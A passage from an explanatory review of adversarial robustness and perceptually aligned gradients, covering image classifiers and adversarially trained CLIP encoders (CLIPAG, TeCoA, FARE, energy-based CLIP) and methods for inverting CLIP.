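# Adversarial Robustness and Human-Aligned Representations in Language, Speech and Multimodal Models

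## What adversarial training does to image classifiers

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right output when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. The subject grew out of image classification, and work on other kinds of model takes its terms and expectations from there. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel photographs it had labelled correctly. Most early work treated this as a security problem and looked for ways to train networks that resisted such changes. Though no one had planned it, those networks were sensitive to things in an image that a person would also point to, such as the edges of the object. Researchers have since asked how far this training brings a network's internal representations closer to human perception, and whether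 it does the same in networks that handle captions, speech or text.

### How the training works

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model makes a mistake even though a person sees the same thing. This limit, called the threat model, is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make, usually written $\Delta$. Ideally, $\Delta$ would contain every change that doesn't alter a human observer's answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that nobody can write down this set, so researchers use crude approximations. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each colour value of each pixel, commonly at 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values) and lets the attacker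 concentrate it wherever it does the most damage.

To find an adversarial example, an attacker follows the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases a chosen output of the model. For an image, the gradient has one number per colour value, so it can be displayed as a picture. If the chosen output is the loss, which measures the model's error, a small step along the gradient increases the error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many such steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit on the total change.

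Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The goal is to find the weights that give the lowest loss when each image is altered in the worst allowed way. Training alternates between two steps: an attack finds a change $\delta$ to each training image that raises the loss, and then the weights are updated to reduce the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach a robust accuracy (the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within the threat model) of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10,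 a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. These figures are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them.

Adversarial training also changes which patterns a network relies on. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). One feature in the dataset agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many others are each only weakly informative, but their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on that average. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones at once, and accuracy falls below 1%. A classifier trained against that attacker relies on the single strong feature instead and is 95% accurate. If real images resemble this dataset, adversarial training makes a network give up predictive but fragile patterns,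 many of which people may never use.

### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues then plotted the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping. The plots looked like static for the standard networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for the adversarially trained ones. The difference was clearer when the team ran attacks with a perturbation limit far larger than the one used in training. Such an attack on a standard network produces a noisy version of the original picture, while on a robust network it often produces something that looks like a picture of another class.

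They reasoned that people are insensitive to the changes in $\Delta$, so a network that has learned to be insensitive to them shares something with human vision. They called the gradient experiments "only exploratory". A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), went further and described robust training as imposing a "human prior" on the features a network can learn. It also reported that robust representations are approximately invertible. Adjusting an image until its representation matches a target picture's recovers the target's salient features.

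The name that stuck is perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that people recognise as showing features of the target class. One obvious worry was that they might be a quirk of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for them in networks made robust by another route, randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the input:

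$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

A small change to $x$ hardly alters the cloud of noisy copies around it, or the average prediction over them, so the predicted label provably stays the same within a certain distance of $x$. Kaur and colleagues smoothed a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and used its gradient to push images towards chosen classes. The images took on coherent features of those classes, much as they do with adversarially trained networks. Strong noise tended to produce a single instance of the target, while weak noise scattered bits of it over the picture. The images often lacked overall coherence (a synthesized solar dish came out as several overlapping dishes), but they showed that the effect is not confined to adversarial training.

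A network doesn't need to be very robust to have readable gradients. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against adversarial changes with progressively tighter size limits. The gradients of the weakest network, trained against changes of 1/255 of the pixel range, still lined up with the image. Yet its robust accuracy under attacks of 8/255 was only 4.5%, compared with 47% for a network trained at that level. A readable gradient therefore shows that a network has had some adversarial training, but is of little use in predicting how well it would withstand a serious attack.

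Nearly all of this evidence consisted of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, a weakness that the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted at the time. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested other people instead. They altered photographs of animals by a fixed, fairly small $\ell_2$ amount, using a network's gradient to steer each one towards a chosen category. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine categories. When an adversarially trained network had guided the change, people chose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size guided by a standard network had no such effect, and neither did blending in pixels from a real photograph of the target. People were still less sensitive than a sister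 network, needing roughly twice as large a change before their answers were equally disrupted. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than pictures of gradients, because it doesn't rely on the researchers' own impressions.

Newer work continues to find this pattern. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct faces from face-recognition models, shows that the gradients of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face.

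### The off-manifold account

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the fullest explanation so far of why resistance to tiny changes makes a gradient legible, and that explanation is geometric.

Almost all possible pixel arrays look like static. Natural images occupy only a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all such arrays. A small change $u$ to a photograph therefore has two parts. One runs along the surface and leads to another plausible photograph, such as one with the ear a little more pointed. The other, $u_{\text{off}}$, leads away from the surface and adds something that natural images do not contain.

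The gradient splits in the same way. For small changes the output moves by roughly $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. If $u$ is random noise with no preferred direction, averaging the squared movement gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The left side measures how much of the model's sensitivity goes to unnatural changes. The right side measures how much of its gradient points in unnatural directions. As the noise shrinks the two become equal, so a model that ignores changes leading away from natural images has only directions towards other natural images left in its gradient. Those are directions a person can make sense of.

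That would still allow a gradient full of natural but irrelevant changes, such as a different lawn behind the dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a signal, which is relevant to the label, and a distractor, which is not. They prove that an ideal classifier, one with full knowledge of how the images of each class arise, has a gradient confined to the signal. They hypothesize that gradients look meaningful exactly when they are confined in this way. The division fails in some datasets, such as those where the background itself indicates the class.

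The penalty in real robust training treats all directions alike, so it does not by itself explain why a network would lose sensitivity to off-surface changes in particular. The proposed explanation is that a network must respond to some changes along the surface to tell cats from dogs, so reducing its sensitivity to those changes increases the ordinary classification loss. Reducing its sensitivity to off-surface changes does not increase that loss, so that sensitivity falls first.

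Measurements by Srinivas and colleagues fit this. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several robustness methods at many strengths, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As the robustness term grew, sensitivity to off-surface changes fell steadily, while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. When the term grew larger still, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most image-like at intermediate strengths, where the networks were robust but still accurate.

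The claim that robust training makes classifiers insensitive to off-surface changes rests on experiments and an informal argument, as its proposers acknowledge. The team compared the gradients with directions supplied by a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, rather than asking people to rate them. It scored the resemblance with LPIPS, a similarity measure computed from another neural network. LPIPS tracks human judgments well on photographs, but its accuracy on pictures of gradients is less certain.

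### Running the implication backwards

If robustness brings readable gradients, training for readable gradients might bring robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this without showing the network a single attacked image. To the usual classification loss they added a term that, for each class, penalises the angle between the network's input gradient and a reference gradient:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

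The "correct" direction $g(x,c)$ from image $x$ towards class $c$ is hard to obtain. The simplest choice was to subtract $x$ from one arbitrary training image of that class. A more principled choice used a diffusion model, which can estimate both the direction that makes an image more plausible in general and the direction that makes it more plausible as a member of class $c$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part specific to that class. The results below are for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10.

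| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_2$ attack (size 0.5) | $\ell_\infty$ attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aligned to one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients aligned to a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligning gradients with the diffusion model raised robust accuracy from zero to near that of adversarial training, but it lowered ordinary accuracy more than adversarial training did. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, it did better than adversarial training on both measures, with robust accuracy of 66% compared with 46% under the $\ell_2$ attack. Raising the weight $\lambda$ made the gradients easier to interpret and the networks more robust.

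So the link runs both ways, at least on small images. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from meaning. Aligning gradients to a single arbitrary picture of a truck gave 47%, even though that picture is a poor guide to making a particular cat look more like a truck. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from giving the gradient any stable, image-like direction. The clear advantage of the diffusion-model gradients suggests that their content matters too.

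### Four things "human-aligned" can mean

The papers above speak of robust networks as "human-aligned", and the phrase covers at least four different findings:

- Readable gradients: people recognise, in the direction that raises a model's output for a class or description, features of that class or description.
- Agreement with similarity judgments: items that people find alike lie close together in the model's representation. The usual test is two-alternative forced choice, in which people say which of two items is more like a reference.
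- Shared invariances: changes that leave the model's internal response as it was also leave human perception as it was. Metamers, synthetic inputs that reproduce a model's response to a natural one, test this.
- Agreement in categorisation: given the same input, the model and people choose the same label, including for inputs unlike those in the training set.

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to human or other primate vision, some based on behaviour and some on brain recordings. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, so a model could score near the top on one and near the bottom on another. Some of this disagreement may reflect flaws in the measures, but it makes inferring one kind of alignment from another risky. Even similarity judgments differ in kind. *Capability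 ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which examined six large vision models, measures coarse similarity of meaning separately from fine similarity of appearance, and finds that alignment with the coarse kind is strongly associated with how interpretable people find a model.

Studies disagree on whether adversarial training makes networks more like the brain. Gaziv and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it brought a network's internal responses closer to those of the primate visual system. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found no such improvement when it compared nine robust ImageNet models with recordings from the visual areas V4 and IT. The nine models closely resembled one another despite their different architectures, so adversarial training may draw networks towards a shared solution that differs from the brain's.

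### Where robust classifiers and people part ways

The most direct and most recent test of categorisation is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). They searched for images on which four of the better robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, disagree. For each pair of classifiers, they assigned one class to each, such as lion to the first and race car to the second, and looked for a picture for which both gave their assigned class a high probability. Earlier attempts had adjusted pixels directly and often produced pictures that nobody could recognise. Here an evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that every picture contained something object-like. The search produced three pictures for each combination of six classifier pairs and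 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total.

Sixty participants each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two competing labels and reporting their confidence. Every image received ten judgments. Each classifier matched individual human choices on the images built around it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance level. The majority vote of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The results were the same when the comparison was restricted to images on which all ten people agreed, or to answers that people called certain.

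The four scores had to average about 50% whatever people answered, because two classifiers disagree on each image and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. Individual scores could still differ. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues estimates that a classifier whose boundaries matched people's would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and none of the four came close. When Reznik and colleagues scored each classifier only on the images built around the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%, so part of the mismatch is specific to whichever network the search had targeted.

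Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer measure of the general gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with participants. The images were still chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the 67.3% figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary photographs. The experiment also included no standard networks, so it cannot show that adversarial training fails to help. In earlier work on small images, described by Reznik and colleagues, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and a standard network disagreed.

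The min-max formula probably explains the gap. It constrains a network only within a small distance of natural images, and the contested pictures lie outside that zone, where the objective doesn't specify the boundaries between categories. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explored this outer region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a class with over 90% confidence. From many such images, they estimated the number of independent directions in which images assigned to a class with that confidence vary. Natural images of one class vary in about 10 directions by this measure. For a standard network, the figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, it fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still around 250 for the most robust network.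 Nearly all the generated images looked like noise to people. The exceptions, including a recognisable horse, dog and deer from a network with 71% robust accuracy, came from the classes with the fewest directions of variation.

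## Pixel gradients in adversarially trained image-text encoders

The input gradient of an image classifier can point only towards the classes in its training data. An image-text encoder is a pair of networks that place images and captions in one shared space. It has no fixed set of classes, so its gradient can point towards anything a caption can describe. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Adversarial training lets people recognise a class in a classifier's gradient. If it has the same effect on CLIP, people should be able to see a caption's content in the gradient, including content that no class label covers.

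### From a caption to the pixels

CLIP has an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that acts as a position in the shared space. The match between an image $x$ and a caption $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t)}{\|f_I(x)\|\,\|f_T(t)\|}$$

OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images. Each training step takes a large batch of $N$ pairs, raises the similarity of every image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. The loss for this is called contrastive:

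$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x_i,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(x_i,t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how heavily the most similar wrong captions count. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images. After training, CLIP can also classify images. A user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one most similar to the image. Tiny perturbations fool this classifier as easily as an ordinary one.

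To compute the gradient $\nabla_x s(x,t)$, one embeds the caption, holds that embedding fixed and differentiates the similarity with respect to the pixels. The caption's embedding is the target, and the image encoder determines which pixel changes move the image's embedding towards it.

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, plotted ordinary CLIP's pixel gradients for photographs and cartoons with various captions and found nothing in them that resembled what the captions described. The plots did show a grid of blocks, because the image encoder was a vision transformer, which cuts each picture into square patches before processing it.

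### Three losses for a robust image encoder

Ganz and Elad carried the min-max problem of adversarial training over to pairs of images and captions. In its simplest form, their objective is

$$\min_{\theta_I}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5}\big(1-s(x+\delta,\,t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta_I$ stands for the weights of the image encoder. An attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that pulls an image furthest from its own caption, and training then pulls the altered image back. In practice the loss also compares each altered image with the other captions in the batch, as CLIP's original training did. Ganz and Elad called the resulting model CLIPAG, for CLIP with perceptually aligned gradients.

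The limit of 1.5 allows an average change of about 1/255 per colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, well below what is usual in research on defences. Ganz and Elad wanted readable gradients more than resistance to attack, and Aggarwal and colleagues had already found that weak adversarial training is enough to produce such gradients in classifiers. A larger limit also risked erasing much of what CLIP had learned from 400 million pairs, because ordinary CLIP is so easy to attack that correcting it might require large changes to the weights.

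Two other methods are common, and Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied both to several image encoders. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs labelled photographs. With $t_k$ as the caption for class $k$ and $y$ as the correct class, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x+\delta,\,t_y)\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(s(x+\delta,\,t_k)\big)}$$

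This is ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, with image-caption similarities in place of class scores. The labels usually come from ImageNet, so the loss involves only a thousand captions and does nothing to keep image embeddings correctly positioned relative to other captions.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses neither labels nor captions:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|f_{\text{orig}}(x)-f_I(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

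The loss trains the new encoder $f_I$ to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder $f_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean one. Since $\delta=0$ is among the allowed changes, the loss also keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the original ones. Any caption that matched an image before should therefore still match it, and the robust encoder can replace the original wherever people already use CLIP. The method also works for image encoders trained without captions, such as DINO.

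All three methods leave the text encoder unchanged. In Ganz and Elad's work, this halved the number of trainable weights and made training more stable. The simple form of their objective rewards only similarity between matching pairs, so if both encoders could change, they could satisfy it by mapping every image and caption to the same vector. A frozen text encoder keeps the vectors of different captions distinct, so the image encoder must learn to map each attacked image close to the vector of its own caption. Comparing each image with the other captions in the batch also guards against this collapse. Because only the image encoder becomes robust, CLIP remains as sensitive as before to small changes in a caption's wording, and making a text encoder robust takes separate methods.

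### Gradients and drawings from CLIPAG

Ganz and Elad compared CLIPAG's gradients with those of ordinary CLIP and of CLIP under randomized smoothing. Smoothing removed much of the blockiness and showed some of what the caption described, but adversarial training showed more. As in the early work on classifiers, the comparison consists of a modest number of pictures that readers have to judge by eye.

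The numbers come from CLIPDraw, a program that makes a drawing by adjusting a set of curves until CLIP rates the result as similar to a caption. At each step, CLIPDraw normally averages the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the drawing. Its creators found that without these alterations, called augmentations, the drawings scored high on similarity but people could not recognise anything in them. Ganz and Elad replaced CLIP with CLIPAG and produced drawings, both with and without augmentations, for 100 captions that ChatGPT wrote in the style of CLIPDraw's own.

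Two other CLIP models, one with a convolutional image encoder (ConvNeXt) and one with a large transformer (ViT-H/14), matched each drawing to the most similar of the 100 captions. Retrieval precision is the share of drawings that a model matches to the right caption, and guessing would give 1%. A separate model, fitted to human ratings of more than 250,000 photographs, gave each drawing an aesthetic score from 1 to 10.

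| Model guiding the drawing | Augmentations | Precision, ConvNeXt judge | Precision, ViT-H/14 judge | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 2% | 1% | 3.70 |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% | 3.98 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% | 4.14 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% | 4.31 |

Without augmentations, ordinary CLIP scores close to chance and CLIPAG scores far above it. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because only the model's own gradient guides the drawing. Augmentations help even more than robustness does, since ordinary CLIP with augmentations beats CLIPAG without them under both judges. With augmentations, switching to CLIPAG adds only 2 points under the ViT-H/14 judge but 21 under the ConvNeXt judge. Because the two judges' scores for the same drawings differ this much, it is hard to say how much robustness still contributes when augmentations are used.

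The drawings were both guided and judged by CLIP models, which could bias the comparison. Neither judge had robust training, so any bias probably favours ordinary CLIP, since patterns that exploit the weaknesses of one ordinary model may also work on another. Ordinary CLIP without augmentations still scored no better than chance, so the direction of the result seems reliable. The percentages are less certain, because nobody asked people to match the drawings to captions. The aesthetic score comes closest to human opinion, but it is based on ratings of how attractive photographs are and doesn't measure whether a drawing shows a particular thing.

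### Pictures made pixel by pixel

Ganz and Elad also made images without the curves or an image generator, using the gradient to change pixels directly. The procedure starts from a blurry patch of colour drawn from a simple statistical model of tiny images. It then follows CLIPAG's gradient towards the caption for 1,000 steps, averaging over augmented copies of the image at each step. The results include recognisable harbours, castles and waterfalls, often in a cartoonish style. Some also contain part of the caption as writing, such as an attempt at the word "fiesta" in a picture for a caption about a fiesta. CLIP matches both objects and written words to captions, so writing part of the caption in the image can raise the similarity.

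To compare these pictures with those of real generators, the team used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). One passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and summarises its internal features for each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance between the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$ is

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

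Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images. Lower scores are better, and sets with the same statistics score zero. On 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, CLIPAG scored 42.3, compared with 27.5 for the original DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE, a diffusion model. Those two models are 40 to 80 times larger than CLIPAG and, unlike CLIPAG, were trained to generate images. Ganz and Elad suspect that CLIPAG's colourful, artistic style worsened its score, because FID is lower for images that resemble the MS-COCO photographs. Since FID compares whole sets, it doesn't measure whether an individual image fits its caption or whether a person would recognise what it shows.

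The score of 42.3 also depends on augmentations. In a follow-up, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) trained a larger CLIPAG that scored 47.6 with augmentations and 82.0 without them. They took this to mean that CLIPAG's gradient at a single image does not contain enough information to produce a realistic picture.

Their explanation starts from what adversarial training leaves out. It teaches the encoder not to give a good picture a low similarity to its caption. It does little to stop the encoder from giving a bad picture a high one, and a procedure that climbs the similarity score is likely to end up at such pictures. The remedy treats similarity as an energy, a quantity that should be low for plausible pairs and high for implausible ones:

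$$E(x,t)=-s(x,t),\qquad p(x,t)=\frac{\exp(-E(x,t))}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At each training step the model makes its own pictures, starting from random noise and following its gradient towards a caption for 50 steps. A contrastive loss then lowers the similarity of these pictures to the caption and raises that of the real image. The full objective adds this energy loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the adversarial loss of CLIPAG:

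$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+0.1\,L_{\text{energy}}$$

With the same architecture as the larger CLIPAG and no augmentations, the energy-based model reached an FID of 26.7, and the largest version reached 23.4. Ganz and Elad also briefly trained the same model with each loss separately and generated pictures for 16 captions. In this small sample, the energy loss alone produced nothing meaningful, the adversarial loss alone produced meaningful but unrealistic content, and the two together gave the best pictures.

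Architecture also matters a good deal. Of two energy-based models of the same size, the one with a convolutional image encoder scored 34.8 and the one with a transformer scored 68.3. The transformer's patches left a visible grid in the pictures. The energy-based models also kept some of CLIP's weaknesses. On a benchmark of captions that combine several objects and properties, the largest one matched colours, shapes and textures to the right objects better than the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 did, but it was worse at placing objects relative to one another.

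The same paper gives a reason to distrust CLIP as a judge. Ganz and Elad tested images of pure noise and photographs that a strong image editor had altered to fit a caption. Ordinary CLIP gave the edited photographs an average similarity of 0.303 and the noise 0.203. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 2/255, the noise scored 0.304. The energy-based model gave the edited photographs 0.202 and the noise 0.091, and the attack raised the noise only to 0.096. Different measures of quality can also rank models differently. The larger CLIPAG with augmentations beat the energy-based model of the same size on CLIP similarity, 33.4 to 31.7, but had a much worse FID.

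### Inverting robust CLIP

Inversion means recovering an input by optimising it until its embedding matches a given one. Croce and colleagues inverted ordinary and robust CLIP without augmentations or a penalty to make the images look natural. They started from a grey image with faint noise and ran 500 steps of an attack algorithm, with an $\ell_2$ limit large enough for a complete picture to form. The target embedding came from either a photograph or a caption. The robust encoders had been trained on ImageNet with TeCoA or FARE, using adversarial changes of up to 4/255 per colour value.

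When the target was a photograph, ordinary CLIP produced noise, while the robust versions produced recognisable reconstructions with roughly the right subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes even small lettering. These reconstructions came from an embedding of only 640 numbers. Changing the starting noise mainly caused small shifts or a left-right flip. At least in the published examples, images that the robust encoder embeds close to a photograph look like ones a person would also call nearly the same.

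When the target was a caption, the robust encoders produced clear features of the subject, including famous paintings and public figures, while ordinary CLIP again produced mostly noise. The pictures were less realistic than those made from photographs. Croce and colleagues suspect that the cause is the modality gap, in which CLIP's image and caption embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space. Matching a caption's embedding exactly would then require moving the image's embedding to a place where no real image lies.

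These results are more favourable than what Salvatore and colleagues found for small classifiers, where most images generated from noise still looked like noise even when the network was robust. The tasks differ in many ways, and the amount and variety of CLIP's training data may partly explain the difference in results.

Croce and colleagues reconstructed 100 photographs with each encoder and used the encoders to score how similar each reconstruction was to its original. Ordinary CLIP's reconstructions scored 0.99 with CLIP itself but only 0.07 with DINO. Reconstructions from the TeCoA and FARE encoders scored 0.49 and 0.43 with DINO. Since DINO learned from images alone and has a different architecture, this is good evidence that the robust reconstructions preserve something real about the photographs. The scores are still hard to interpret on their own, because ordinary CLIP's reconstructions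 scored 0.64 with the TeCoA encoder even though they look like static. Croce and colleagues also compared the encoders with human judgments of which of two images is more like a third, and found that robust training improved agreement. However, that test concerns distances between embeddings and does not show whether people can recognize what is in the reconstructions.

### Readable pictures from ordinary CLIP

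Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP for captions such as "a panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals". At each step they randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and recoloured copies of the image, and sometimes added noise. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and they started with a 64 by 64 pixel image and enlarged it twice. Quality depended on the amount of training data, with a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs giving much better pictures than models of the same design trained on 12 or 15 million. None of these models was robust, so robustness cannot explain the difference.

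Readable pictures can also misrepresent the caption. When the caption described a big dog chasing a small kitten, inversion produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that CLIP treats a caption more like a set of words than a sentence.

*VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), which used CLIP to steer an image generator, argues that augmentations help so much because they reduce noise in the gradient. Most of a picture's meaning survives cropping, flipping and recolouring, so averaging the gradient over such copies gives a steadier signal. *FuseDream* (2021) describes the effect in terms of robustness. A simple gradient attack raised CLIP's plain score without visibly changing the picture, but the same kind of attack failed against a score averaged over augmented copies. In another test, a generator started from a picture of a dog and was optimised to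 match a caption describing a white cat. Optimising the plain score barely changed the picture, while optimising the averaged score soon produced the cat. Resisting a simple attack is weak evidence of robustness, but randomized smoothing gets its provable robustness from the same kind of averaging.

On this reading, ordinary CLIP with augmentations is no longer a plain non-robust model, because the score that the procedure maximises is probably more robust than CLIP's own, even though the weights are the same. When Croce and colleagues added CLIPAG's augmentations to their own inversions, ordinary CLIP also gave interpretable pictures, although the robust encoders' pictures were better and had much less fine-grained noise. They left augmentations out of their main experiments because people who use CLIP to compare images give it one view of each, so a picture optimised over 32 altered views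 does not show what the encoder responds to in normal use.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, added a different ingredient. They wrote the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimised all the layers at once:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}U_rP_r\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the layer with $r\times r$ pixels, $U_r$ is the operation that enlarges it to full size, and the $\tanh$ keeps colour values within the valid range. Fort and Whitaker say that they have no complete theory of why this works, but part of the reason follows from the formula. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the full-size sum and $\eta$ is the step size, one step on every layer changes the sum by

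$$\eta\sum_r U_rU_r^{\top}g$$

The operation $U_r^{\top}$ sums the gradient over all the full-size pixels that each coarse pixel covers. The coarse layers therefore amplify gradients that have the same sign across a region, while gradients with opposite signs at neighbouring pixels, as in static, cancel out. As a result, the picture develops broad shapes before fine texture, whichever encoder supplies the gradient.

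With random shifts and noise as well, 100 steps were enough to turn ordinary CLIP's gradients into coherent volcanoes, city scenes and national flags. In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding augmentations and averaging over three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the resolution layers then made the result look natural. They report that neither the layers nor the augmentations are sufficient alone. One CLIP model is enough, though some worked badly for reasons the team could not identify. The evidence is again a selection of pictures. Fort and Whitaker also point out that the frequencies in the pictures follow the same statistical law as those in natural images, but the layered form itself favours coarse detail, so this may result as much from the method as from CLIP.

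Ordinary CLIP already holds enough information about how things look to produce a recognisable picture, which limits how much of the result can be attributed to robust training. Many images share almost the same embedding, some readable and some that look like static, and the search method affects which kind is found. A readable picture at the end of an optimisation is therefore weak evidence that a model's gradients are perceptually aligned. Tests whose search method does not favour readable images give stronger evidence. Robust training makes a large difference in these tests, both in the drawings made without augmentations and in the plain inversions of Croce and colleagues. A score may have to be stable under meaningless changes to the image before its gradient becomes readable, and robust training and averaging over altered copies may be two ways to get that stability. This is consistent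 with the methods described here, since all those that get readable pictures from ordinary CLIP involve some averaging of this kind.

Better use of human judges would help settle how readable these pictures are. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the multi-resolution method to Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They optimised pictures to match the model's internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter", then asked GPT-5 what each picture showed. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals in pictures made from the first layer. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues caution that people would not easily recognise many of the pictures that GPT-5 named correctly, and some contained text describing the word instead of an image of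 it. The retrieval precision in the CLIPDraw experiment also depends on a model's judgement, so a figure such as 32% could be well above the share of drawings that people would match to the right caption.

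## Robust image encoders as measures of perceived similarity

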